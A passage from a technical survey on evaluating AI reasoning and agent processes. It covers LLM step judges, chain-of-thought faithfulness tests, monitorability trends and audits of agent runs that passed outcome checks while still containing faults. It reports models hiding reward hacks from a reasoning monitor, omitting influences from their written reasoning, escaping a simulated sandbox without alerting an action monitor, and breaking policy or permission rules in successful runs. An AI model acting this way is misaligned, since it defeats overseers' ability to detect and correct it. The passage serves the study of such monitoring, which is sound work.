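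Xie and colleagues then added step rewards, based on a checklist for each problem, to the usual outcome reward. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 72.5%, compared with 67.3% for a strong method that used outcomes alone. The evidence for better reasoning is weaker. On 30 competition problems, they compared their method with one that uses a checklist to give each whole solution a single score. A wrong step appeared in 2 of the 12 right answers from the single-score method and in none of the 14 from theirs. Chance alone would produce a difference like this about one time in five.

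### Auditing a metric meant to check reasoning

Wen and colleagues also tested their theory with a new metric. Earlier researchers had used Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K sampled solutions has the right answer, to question whether outcome training teaches any new reasoning. With enough samples, the model often did as well before this training as after it. Wen and colleagues replied that the original model was often reaching right answers by bad reasoning. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts a solution only if a judge model also approves its chain of thought, meaning its written reasoning. If D of G sampled solutions have both a right answer and approved reasoning, then

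CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k solutions from n. Pass@K uses the same formula with D replaced by the number of right answers. For example, if 2 of 4 solutions have right answers and the judge approves only 1 of those, Pass@2 is 5/6 and CoT-Pass@2 is 1/2.

Under the new metric, the outcome-trained model stayed ahead on two sets of competition problems, even with 1,024 samples. It had little or no advantage on the three other benchmarks. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training themselves, the share of correct answers whose reasoning was approved rose from the start. After 180 training steps, the model was answering nearly all the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

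These results depend on the judge, and Taşaltı and colleagues tested whether judges notice bad reasoning. They used the two edits described earlier, which changed one number mid-solution or deleted the last quarter of the reasoning, and added two that affected the answer. One changed only the final answer, and the other replaced the right answer with the same wrong value wherever it appeared. The 720 original solutions covered five sets of problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. Each judge read every variant three times, and its verdict was the majority of the three. The table shows how often the judges accepted the reasoning.

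| Variant | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill, the metric's original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed mid-solution | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter deleted | 8 points below unedited | 6 points below | 3 points below |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong answer used throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The planted numeric error made no measurable difference to any judge. For V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, the data rule out a change of more than about 1.5 points in either direction. These two judges usually rejected solutions in which only the final answer was wrong. But they accepted a wrong answer more often when the reasoning contained the same wrong value, even though those solutions had more errors. A judge that checked the mathematics would not do this, so they were probably relying heavily on whether the reasoning agreed with the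 answer. R1-distill did not show this pattern, but it accepted most of the wrong answers.

One altered number doesn't always break an argument, because later lines may use the right value. A lenient judge could then reasonably treat the error as a slip. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each altered number affected later steps. But such leniency would not explain why two judges were more willing to accept a wrong answer when it ran through the whole solution.

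If judges mostly approve reasoning that agrees with the answer, CoT-Pass@K should add little to Pass@K once most of a model's solutions look sound and reach the right answer. With 64 samples per problem, the average gap between the two metrics was 19.7 points for an older generation of models and 4.1 for a newer one. The judge still rejected about 5% of the newer models' right-answer solutions, but under CoT-Pass@K a problem counts as solved if the judge approves just one of the 64.

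Part of the gap comes from a length limit rather than from reasoning. When Gemma 4 judged solutions from newer models that produce long reasoning, the gap was 5.7 points. Many of its judgments hit the limit before reaching a verdict, and counting those as approvals removed 92.7% of the gap.

The audit doesn't show that outcome training fails to improve reasoning. Wen and colleagues' theorem does not involve a judge, and they checked some of the hardest cases by hand. But the metric is weak evidence for their claim if its judge accepts planted errors as often as clean solutions. Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing such a metric publish how its judge responds to planted errors and report the plain Pass@K score alongside the metric.

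### What happens when the judge has the answer

A planted error may be easier to overlook than a real one. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) studied real errors. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote step-by-step solutions to 79 difficult physics questions, giving 237 solutions. Physicists labelled 174 of them, and two AI models labelled and debated all 237. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing who had proposed each label.

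Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but an error in the reasoning. The hidden-fault share of an answer match was therefore 24 of 154, or 16%. Most of the 24 errors did little harm:

| Error in a right-answer solution | Number |
|---|---|
| In an exploratory attempt, or repaired later | 8 |
| In a side claim | 7 |
| A numerical or algebraic slip that didn't affect the answer | 7 |
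| A substantive failure of the argument | 2 |

One of the two substantive failures was on a question about whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a mute is fitted to the bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but the reason it gave was that the amplitude decreases, when the actual reason is that the mute adds mass. If only substantive failures count as faults, the hidden-fault share is 2 of 154, or 1.3%, so the definition of a fault changes the figure twelvefold.

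Yeadon and colleagues then asked eight models to find the first error in each solution, with and without the reference answer. The prompt with the answer described it as correct but warned that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Having the answer raised the rate at which models flagged errors in wrong-answer solutions by 30 percentage points. On the 24 right-answer solutions that contained an error, the flag rate fell by 8 points, with a 95% interval from a 20-point fall to a 3-point rise. The results give no evidence that the answer helped with these 24 solutions, but the sample is too small to establish that it hurt.

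A single overall score would hide this difference. Balanced accuracy, the average of the flag rate on faulty solutions and the pass rate on sound ones, rose from 0.64 to 0.80 when the judges had the answer. A rule that ignored the reasoning and flagged every solution whose answer differed from the reference would score 0.89, but it would catch none of the 24 faulty solutions whose answers matched the reference.

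Yeadon and colleagues tested the effect of the answer directly on seven of the eight models by keeping the solutions the same and swapping the reference answer. For 82 wrong-answer solutions, they presented the solution's own wrong answer as the correct one. The flag rate was 66 points lower than with the true reference and 39 points lower than with no reference. For 50 sound solutions, they supplied a wrong reference answer, and the flag rate rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge marked a step in the middle of the sound reasoning as wrong.

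The swap even made judges miss errors they had previously found. In 177 cases, a judge had identified the exact first wrong step without seeing a reference answer. Judges passed 2 of these solutions when given the true answer, but 98 when given the wrong answer that the solution reached. Stronger models were also affected, with Claude Fable 5 flagging 83% of the wrong-answer solutions without a reference and 19% when the reference matched the wrong answer.

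Wrong reference answers also occur by accident. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from the exam they used and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically defective.

A judge can reasonably use a trusted answer, because a right answer is some evidence that the reasoning was sound. But an evaluator who wants to measure how well the judge detects silent faults should withhold the trusted answer. For an agent, that means hiding both the run's pass/fail result and the target database from the step judge.

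### Step labels for agents that use tools

Agents also make mistakes that have no counterpart in a mathematical solution, such as accepting a customer's claim without looking it up. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. The neutral label covered reasonable exploration that made little progress. After a mistake, later steps that depended on it also counted as incorrect until the agent corrected it. Two annotators labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps.

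| Tasks | Incorrect steps in failed runs | Incorrect steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions using Wikipedia | 64.6% | 14.0% |
| GAIA: research on the web | 62.6% | 12.4% |
| BFCL: series of tool calls | 31.9% | 3.8% |
| τ²-bench: customer service | 48.0% | 8.0% |

Steps in successful runs were much better on average, but some were still wrong. These figures count steps rather than runs, so they are not hidden-fault shares. In a 12-step run, a single bad step makes up about 8% of the steps.

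Fan and colleagues then asked 20 models to label the same steps. The best, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps. In 65.8% of runs, it correctly identified the first incorrect step or recognized that there was none. Based on the benchmark's label counts, labeling every step as correct would match roughly 60% of the labels, and several smaller models did no better. Even the best model tended to label too many steps as correct, a serious weakness in a check meant to find faults in runs that look successful.

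Models that labelled steps well also tended to be good at predicting whether a run had succeeded, with a correlation of 0.81. This correlation only compares models with one another, so it doesn't show that step labels add little. A capable model may be good at both tasks and still find different problems with each.

Fan and colleagues tested this by having models choose the best of eight runs on GAIA tasks. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as the judge, choosing a run by its predicted outcome gave a right answer 56.6% of the time. Using step labels to choose among the runs predicted to succeed raised this to 64.2%. All five judges did better with both signals, although some gains were tiny. The reported scores are all multiples of 1/53, so the rise of 7.6 points probably represents four questions. Because the scores count only right answers, they show that step labels can help predict the outcome,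 but they don't measure how many faulty successes the labels would catch.

### When a step check adds detection

A step check adds detection when, among runs that passed the outcome check, it flags faulty ones more often than sound ones. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics solutions, judges without the reference answer flagged about 52% of the 24 faulty solutions that passed the outcome check and 35% of the sound solutions. At those rates, if 500 of 10,000 passing runs were faulty, the judges would catch 260 of them and raise about 3,300 false alarms. Few developers could review that many. Giving the judges the reference answer widened the gap between the two flag rates only from 17 to 19 points, so nearly all the benefit of having the answer came from solutions that an answer match would reject anyway.

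The step judge on Mohammadi's support desk did much better, flagging every skipped eligibility check and none of the 100 clean runs. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A judge can find a missing eligibility check by comparing a short list of tool calls with a written procedure, but to find an error in a physics derivation it has to redo some of the physics. It is easier to check whether the conclusion looks right instead.

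A step check therefore adds the most when a rule or tool result shows what should have happened and the judge has to examine that evidence without knowing the outcome. It is likely to give the same verdict as the outcome check when the judge has the reference answer or relies on whether the reasoning agrees with the conclusion. A reward model trained on final answers can still learn to recognise bad steps, as Uesato and colleagues found, but only if those steps tend to make the answer wrong. Nothing in its training would teach it that skipping an eligibility check is wrong if the agents in its training data skipped the check and still reached the right answer.

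To find out whether a step check detects faulty reasoning or only recognises wrong answers, evaluators can measure its paired discrimination on planted faults that don't change the outcome. Testing on failed runs can't show this, because a check that only recognises wrong answers would do well on them.

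## When the written reasoning is not what produced the answer

A step check that reads an agent's thoughts relies on them being faithful, meaning that they reflect what produced the agent's answer. Written reasoning can be unfaithful by leaving out something that influenced the answer or by including steps the model didn't use. Two experiments from 2023 became the standard tests for these failures.

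### Biased prompts and corrupted steps

Turpin and colleagues (2023) looked for omissions in the written reasoning by biasing the prompt. If every worked example in a prompt has the answer "A", a model may pick up the pattern, answer "A" to the next question, and justify this without mentioning the pattern. The experimenter can detect the influence by checking whether the answer changes when the bias is removed. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, summarises the finding as showing that the reasoning does not always match the factors that drove the answer.

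Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether models use their written reasoning by cutting it short or corrupting it, then checking whether the answer changed. Accuracy sometimes fell, which suggests that at least some of the text helped produce the answer.

This second test applies mutation testing to the model itself. The original reasoning is the clean parent, the corrupted copy is the mutant, and a changed answer is a kill. With a test suite, a surviving mutant casts doubt on the tests, but here it casts doubt on the reasoning, because the answer apparently didn't depend on the corrupted step. Mutants may also survive for other reasons, so the evaluator has to sort these survivors too.

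### What an unchanged answer can mean

Suppose an agent is refunding a €120 purchase, minus a 10% restocking fee. It writes that the fee is €12 and subtracts it to get €108. An evaluator changes the fee in that thought to €21 and lets the agent continue, but the agent still refunds €108. This result has at least four possible explanations, and a control can rule out each one.

| Explanation | Control | Result that rules it out |
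|---|---|---|
| The agent never used its written reasoning | Ask for the amount with no written reasoning | The agent gets it wrong |
| It repaired the error in later text | Make it answer straight after the corrupted step | It already gives €108 |
| It worked out the amount again from the request and policy | Hide the request, policy and tool results, but keep the reasoning | It still gives €108 |
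| It copied €108 from a later line | Remove every later line that states the amount | It still gives €108 |

One control is rarely enough to show whether a written step produced the answer. An agent that can give the right amount without writing anything may still have used its calculation when it had one. If the agent can't give the right amount without writing, it needed the reasoning as a whole but may not have needed this particular step. In the arithmetic experiments described earlier, Phan and colleagues applied the third control by hiding the question.

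For an agent, hiding the customer's request isn't enough, because the same facts may also appear in the tool results. Copying a figure from those results may also be correct. If the eligibility check authorises €108 and the procedure is to refund exactly that amount, an agent that copies the figure and ignores its own faulty arithmetic has followed the procedure.

### How one line can distort the test

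A changed answer is also ambiguous. Garcia gave language models school arithmetic problems with worked solutions and asked for the final answer. Each solution ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia divided the solutions into thirds and corrupted one third at a time by swapping operations, such as plus and minus, and adding 1 to the numbers. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on solutions with and without the answer line.

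| Part corrupted | With the answer line | Without the answer line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| First third | 98% | 94% |
| Middle third | 97% | 90% |
| Last third | 21% | 92% |

In the first column, the last steps appear to matter far more than the others because corrupting the last third also changed the stated answer, which the model was mostly copying. With the answer line removed, the loss from corrupting the last third fell from 76 percentage points to 4, and the middle third mattered most.

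The same line can also hide corruption in the solution. With the line in place, corrupting the whole middle third of a solution did not lower accuracy, so an evaluator might conclude that the model had repaired the damage. Without the line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by about 6 points. The model still answered most problems correctly, compared with only 6% when it was given the question alone. It therefore needed the worked solution, but could usually cope with errors in any one third of it.

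Garcia also varied the reasoning and the answer line separately, on 300 problems for each combination:

| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Right reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

When the answer line was right, corrupted reasoning barely lowered accuracy, so Garcia's conclusion that the line matters far more than the reasoning is true in that case. But the model didn't ignore the reasoning, because sound reasoning raised accuracy from 2% to 40% when the line was wrong.

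Larger Qwen 2.5 models were much less likely to follow a wrong answer line after sound reasoning. On the same kind of solution, the 7-billion-parameter model followed it in 59% of cases, the 14-billion model in 6%, and the 32-billion model in 1%. The wording and the model family also mattered. With a more forceful wrong ending, the 7-billion model followed it every time, and two other 14-billion models, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, followed wrong lines in 30% and 48% of cases. Without the answer line, the 32-billion Qwen 2.5 model answered every problem correctly, even when Garcia corrupted the last third of the solution.

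The position of the wrong answer also made a large difference. When Garcia put it above the question instead of at the end of the solution, the 7-billion-parameter model followed it in only 2% of cases.

The models' reasoning may still have been useful while they were writing it. Garcia had the 3-billion-parameter model write its own solutions, interrupted it after each step, and asked for the answer. It was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% after a complete solution, so it was working towards the answer as it wrote. But when Garcia gave it its own finished solutions with a wrong answer line, it gave that wrong answer in 69% of cases. A test that corrupts finished reasoning measures how a model reads a solution, which can differ from how it produced one.

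### Three controls for corrupted reasoning

Garcia proposes three requirements for any experiment of this kind:

1. **A question-only control.** The model must do significantly better with the reasoning than with the question alone. Otherwise, it may be ignoring the reasoning, and its resistance to corruption shows nothing.
2. **A record of where the answer appears.** If the solutions all state it in the same place, the evaluator should repeat the experiment with that statement removed.
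3. **Corruption at every position.** The evaluator should corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

The third control matters because which part of a solution is important depends on the kind of solution. Garcia wrote 60 harder problems whose solutions define the key quantities at the start and never state the answer at the end. On these problems, corrupting the first third of the solution reduced Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third reduced it only to 70%.

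Removing the answer line can cause errors. In one version, Garcia replaced it with a sentence about verifying the computation, and the 7-billion-parameter model gave 94 of 100 answers with the wrong sign. A more neutral sentence mostly fixed this, but accuracy on uncorrupted solutions was 27%, compared with 61% with the answer line. Garcia therefore looked separately at 76 problems that the model solved both with and without the line. On those, corrupting the last third of the solution lowered accuracy by 97 points with the line and 11 without it. This supports the main finding, although Garcia selected the 76 problems using the model's results.

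These experiments used models of up to 32 billion parameters and tidy solutions with a standard ending. An agent's record is messier, but the same figure often appears in it several times before the agent acts on it. An evaluator who corrupts one mention should find the others before concluding that the agent repaired the error. As the previous section showed, judges that read finished reasoning can make a similar mistake by accepting an argument because it agrees with its conclusion.

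### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Later models write long reasoning before they answer and are trained to make that reasoning useful. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that even these models could use a hint to choose an answer without saying so.

Emmons and colleagues (2025) attributed earlier failures to tasks that the model could do without written reasoning. On those tasks, it may have settled on an answer first and justified it afterwards. If a task is too hard to do without writing, they argued, the reasoning has to contain the work, and a reader should be able to follow it. In their experiments on such tasks, readers of the reasoning detected what they were looking for almost perfectly.

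Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) show in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that this explanation is incomplete. They gave models difficult classification tasks, such as choosing among ten thyroid conditions from a patient's details and laboratory results. They then removed one detail, such as the patient's sex, and measured how often the model still reached the right diagnosis. To make sure the reasoning was necessary, they kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving that diagnosis without reasoning.

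Let p₁ be the rate of a given answer when the detail is present, and p₀ the rate when it is absent. At least this share of the answers given with the detail present must have depended on it:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose the refund agent may approve requests that are a few days late, but its policy forbids it from considering the customer's tone. It approves 60 of 100 angry requests, but only 45 of 100 polite requests that are otherwise identical. Then R = (60 − 45)/60, or 25%, so the angry tone influenced at least 15 of the 60 approvals. If the agent gives the tone as a reason in only 3 of the 60, it left that influence out of at least 12 others.

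Bürger and colleagues take the share of answers whose reasoning uses the detail, divide it by R, and cap the result at 1. The refund agent would score 0.05/0.25, or 0.2. On the thyroid cases, Qwen3-8B scored close to zero for two details, the patient's sex and a field called "query on thyroxine". Sex influenced at least 19% of its correct diagnoses and the thyroxine field at least 24%, but its written reasoning almost never used either. In a second set of medical cases, with 48 possible diagnoses, the written reasoning also mostly left out age and sex.

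The patient's sex and the thyroxine field affected the model's answer mostly by changing what it wrote in its reasoning, although the reasoning never mentioned them. Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model instead used these details only at the end, when it gave its answer. They took reasoning that the model had written without the detail and found the earliest point at which its answer had settled. They then inserted the detail into the prompt, left the reasoning unchanged up to that point, and forced an immediate answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field.

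The details in this experiment are harmless, and a patient's sex can be a legitimate part of a diagnosis. The largest model tested had 31 billion parameters. A model could also get a perfect score by listing every detail as influential. But the results show that reasoning can be necessary for an answer and still omit something that shaped it.

Bürger and colleagues suggest that the reasoning will become informative again when the behaviour requires many consecutive steps of thought. If they are right, someone reading it is more likely to catch an agent working out a complicated way round a permission than an agent that is slightly more generous to angry customers.

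### Harder tasks without written reasoning

Whether a task needs written reasoning depends on the model, and newer models need less of it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks this as part of monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

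One of their tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. For models tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes. Deciding on a refund is far easier than a 40-minute competition problem, so a current model may not need written reasoning to do it. If so, the argument that necessary reasoning has to be informative offers little assurance about the refund desk.

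AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words. The test shows that models can control what they write when asked, but it doesn't measure how often they do so unprompted.

Models' ability to control what they write in their reasoning seems to have grown quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little of this control. Gemini 3.1 Pro may already have been an exception. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that the model has very strong control, which nobody noticed at its release because the benchmark for measuring it did not yet exist.

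By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had identified several causes. Models that predicted text better before further training could do more without written reasoning, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with text prediction and urges every leading developer to publish its own figures.

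### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Training can also teach a model to stop mentioning what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that recognises the tests instead of solving the problem.

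In a passage that Cheng quotes, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

For a check that flags a run only when the model mentions a hack, that share is the miss rate. It more than tripled although nobody had changed the check. Suppose 10% of solutions contain a hack, and honest solutions never mention one. Among the solutions whose reasoning looks clean, the share containing a hack would rise from 1.2% to 3.9%:

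before: (0.10 × 0.112) / (0.10 × 0.112 + 0.90) ≈ 0.012

after: (0.10 × 0.364) / (0.10 × 0.364 + 0.90) ≈ 0.039

In a comparable run after Google removed the thoughts from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google cites this result as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

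### Thoughts, actions and observations

The agent writes its own thoughts, but the surrounding software records its tool calls and their results. If the agent writes "eligibility confirmed" and the log contains no eligibility check, the log shows that the agent never ran one. A step check should therefore rely on actions and observations wherever they can reveal the fault.

| Process fault | Best evidence | Could the agent hide it by writing different thoughts? |
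|---|---|---|
| It skipped the eligibility check | The log of tool calls | No |
| It refunded an amount that no tool authorised | The refund call and earlier tool results | No |
| It misread the policy but paid the right amount | Its thoughts, compared with the policy | Yes |
| The customer's tone influenced its decision | Repeated runs in which only the tone changes | No |

Removing an agent's written reasoning often makes little difference. Ghafouri's clinical judges, for example, gained nothing from the reasoning once they had the agent's tool calls and their results.

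The fault in the last row can't be detected from a single log, because every call in it may be proper. Comparing many runs can show that tone affects the agent's decisions, but not which refunds it affected. An evaluator can therefore report such an influence as a property of the agent, but can't use it to label individual runs as faulty.

Checks that read only actions can also miss misbehavior, particularly when an agent is trying to avoid detection. In another AISI test, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the least protected version, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16%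 of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

Thoughts are still worth reading for leads. If an agent writes "I'll skip the eligibility check to save time", the evaluator can check the log to see whether it did. Thoughts that contain nothing suspicious are much weaker evidence that the run was sound, and weaker still if training has discouraged the agent from mentioning its faults.

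This also limits what planted faults can show about a check that reads thoughts. An operator that inserts a false sentence into a thought always gives the check something to find, but a real agent may make the same mistake without writing it down. A high score on planted faults therefore shows that the check can recognise a stated fault, but not how often agents state their faults.

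## How often real successful runs hide a faulty process

Tests with planted faults can't measure how often an agent's ordinary successes come from a faulty process, so several groups audited real successful runs in 2026. The share they flagged ranges from under 1% to 92%.

These headline figures are hidden-fault shares, not miss rates, because they leave out the faulty runs that failed. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) is unusual in giving figures for both. It uses AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle banking and other everyday services. Of 570 successful training runs, 71 violated the policy, a hidden-fault share of 12%. In the banking tasks, 41 of the 165 runs that violated the policy succeeded, so the outcome check had a miss rate of 25%.

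### What the auditors looked for

Most of the audits look for broken rules. Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent had followed the policy, described it correctly, done what it claimed, reported data accurately, respected the user's wishes and answered every question. A success that failed any of these six tests counted as corrupt. About 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt in both domains, compared with 76% and 78% of Mistral's. In retail, Mistral succeeded more often than Kimi (68% against 61%), but Kimi had the higher success rate once corrupt successes were excluded (27% against 16%).

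*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) derives its rules from the agent's own instructions instead of using a fixed set of tests. Its tool, AgentPex, uses GPT-5 mini to extract the rules and then judge each run against them. For one airline run from τ²-bench, it extracted 68 rules about the agent's output and 36 about the order of its steps. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect benchmark score, 48 contained at least one violation.

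Code can also decide whether an agent broke a rule. In *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills*, Vo, Doshi and Sheinin (2026) had agents divide a company's revenue among nine software applications according to the computing resources each one used. A second task also had them compare each application's revenue with its costs. Of 240 runs, 164 passed all seven checks on the final state, but 151 of those failed at least one check on the steps, such as a requirement to read stored data back from the database before using it. Most of these checks were fixed rules, but a model judged a few arguments that could be written in several valid ways.

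*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) simulates 47 cases in which an agent helps a patient get care, for example by arranging a new walker. Whenever the agent acts, software checks whether it has the necessary permission and evidence, and whether the action is prohibited. Across 14 models, 921 runs reached every required outcome, but 254 of them (28%) broke a rule. In 164 of those 254, the agent lacked a permission it needed. Among successful runs, 14% of GPT-5.6 Terra's and 36% of Claude Opus 5's broke a rule.

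Two other audits score how well the agent worked, whether or not it broke a rule. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 problems from SWE-bench Verified. For each problem, its software merges several other passing runs into a map of known good routes. It scores each run out of 100, based partly on how closely the run matches the map and how steadily it moves from exploring the code to editing and testing it. A passing run that scores below 47 is called a "Lucky Pass". There were 122 of these, or 10.7% of the total, and the share ranged from 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's passing runs to 23.2% of GPT-4.1's.

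In *ClawTrack*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 grade every turn of more than 16,000 runs by 21 models on whether the turn serves the goal, avoids waste, uses the available information and verifies results. A run is a lucky pass if its task score is at least 0.75 but its process score is below 0.60.

| Audit | What counts as a fault | What decides | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
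| Vo and colleagues | Failing any of the checks on the steps | Mostly fixed rules | 151 of 164 (92%) |
| Sharma and colleagues | Breaking any rule drawn from the instructions, or departing from a predicted plan | GPT-5 mini | 48 of 58 (83%) |
| Cao and colleagues | Failing any of six tests | GPT-5 | 27–78%, by model and domain |
| Vasudevan and colleagues | Missing permission or evidence, or a prohibited action | Fixed rules | 254 of 921 (28%) |
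| Wu and colleagues (ClawTrack) | Process score below 0.60 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.2% |
| *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, AgentDojo | Breaking a coded policy rule | Fixed rules | 71 of 570 (12%) |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Process score below 47 | Fixed rules | 122 of 1,136 (10.7%) |
| *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, τ²-bench airline | Breaking a coded policy rule | Fixed rules | 10 of 189 (5%) and 1 of 152 (0.7%) |

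### Why the figures differ so much

The highest rates come from audits that count any violation, however small. In one of Sharma and colleagues' examples, a customer suspects that she has booked several flights for the same day. The agent finds the conflicts and cancels the two reservations she chooses. AgentPex marks the run down because the agent said her itinerary "now makes more sense", which breaks a rule against subjective comments. It also marks the run down because the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, and because it didn't look up the reservations again afterwards, a step from a plan that GPT-5 mini had predicted for the task.

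AgentPex found 723 violations across all of Claude's runs, successful or not, and 449 of them involved writing to the customer while calling a tool. The airline's instructions forbid this, so these are real process faults under the specification, but they matter much less than o4-mini's seven failures to verify a customer's identity before changing an account. Cao and colleagues also give every violation equal weight. In the physics solutions described earlier, 24 of the 154 with right answers contained an error, but only two of those errors were substantive.

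The number of checks also affects how many runs are flagged. Vo and colleagues' revenue task has 97 checks on the steps. If each run had a 2.5% chance of failing each check independently, 91% of runs would fail at least one (1 − 0.975⁹⁷). The real checks are not independent, but a long list will still flag many runs that are mostly correct.

All 109 revenue runs that passed the final-state checks failed at least one other check. They all used the same applications and the same two weeks of data, so a single disputed rule could affect every run. In one frequent disagreement, the agent recorded memory use for a server whose memory couldn't sensibly be divided among the applications. The check expected zero, but the agent's instructions didn't say what to record. Vo and colleagues treat this as a gap in the specification and warn that a flagged run is "not necessarily a confirmed operational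 defect". They did not separate the harmless deviations from the harmful ones, which evaluators also have to do with surviving mutants.

BABA-Bench's lower figure is arguably more worrying than AgentPex's 83%. Acting without a patient's consent is serious, and the agents could have avoided it. The researchers had confirmed that every case has at least one safe way to achieve the required outcomes.

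The rate can vary widely even within one kind of task, such as airline customer service. Cao and colleagues flagged 27–78% of successes in τ-bench's airline domain. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* applied coded rules to successes in the similar τ²-bench domain and found violations in 10 of 189 in one set of runs and 1 of 152 in another. Differences between the agents explain some of the gap. In another study that paper cites, 17 of 98 successful runs by a different model broke a coded rule.

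The rest of the gap probably depends on which faults each method can detect. When an agent makes a forbidden change to the database, the final state is often wrong too, so the outcome check rejects the run and it is never audited. The faults that remain in successful runs are more often in what the agent said. In Kimi's successful but corrupt airline runs, 48% of the violations were false statements about the policy, which a rule about tool calls would miss.

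In 26 of the 71 AgentDojo cases, the forbidden call made the change the user had requested, so an agent could not complete the task without violating the policy.

### Lucky passes that may be wasteful, wrong or sound

The audits based on quality scores mix several kinds of problem. Sahoo and colleagues divide their 122 Lucky Passes into five groups:

| What the agent did | Runs |
|---|---|
| Tried repeatedly until something worked | 42 |
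| Made a partial fix that the tests accepted | 41 |
| Made a quick fix without testing it | 19 |
| Took a valid but unusual route | 15 |
| Explored far more than necessary | 5 |

The 41 partial fixes are mainly failures of the test suite. An incomplete patch is a wrong result, and stronger tests could catch it without anyone reading the agent's steps. The 15 unusual routes are valid by Sahoo and colleagues' description, and leaving them out lowers the rate from 10.7% to 9.4%.

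Excessive exploration is expensive, but it isn't necessarily a process fault. In one run, GPT-4.1 made a one-line fix, ran the relevant tests successfully at step 43, and then kept looking through the code for another 57 steps. A developer paying for 2.6 million tokens would want to know about the extra steps, but they are no reason to doubt the patch.

ClawTrack gives a similar example of a lucky pass. The agent got a perfect task score despite spending turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches, which lowered its process score to 0.38. Across all runs, the correlation between process quality and task success was 0.466, so process scores account for only about 22% of the variation in success (0.466 squared). Some of the correlation may exist because harder tasks lower both scores.

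Wu and colleagues trained models on 5,000 successful runs chosen either at random or for their high process scores. The smallest model's average task score was 0.326 with the random runs and 0.410 with the high-scoring ones, and two larger models showed similar gains. The process score therefore helped identify better training data among runs that had all succeeded.

### How far to trust the detectors

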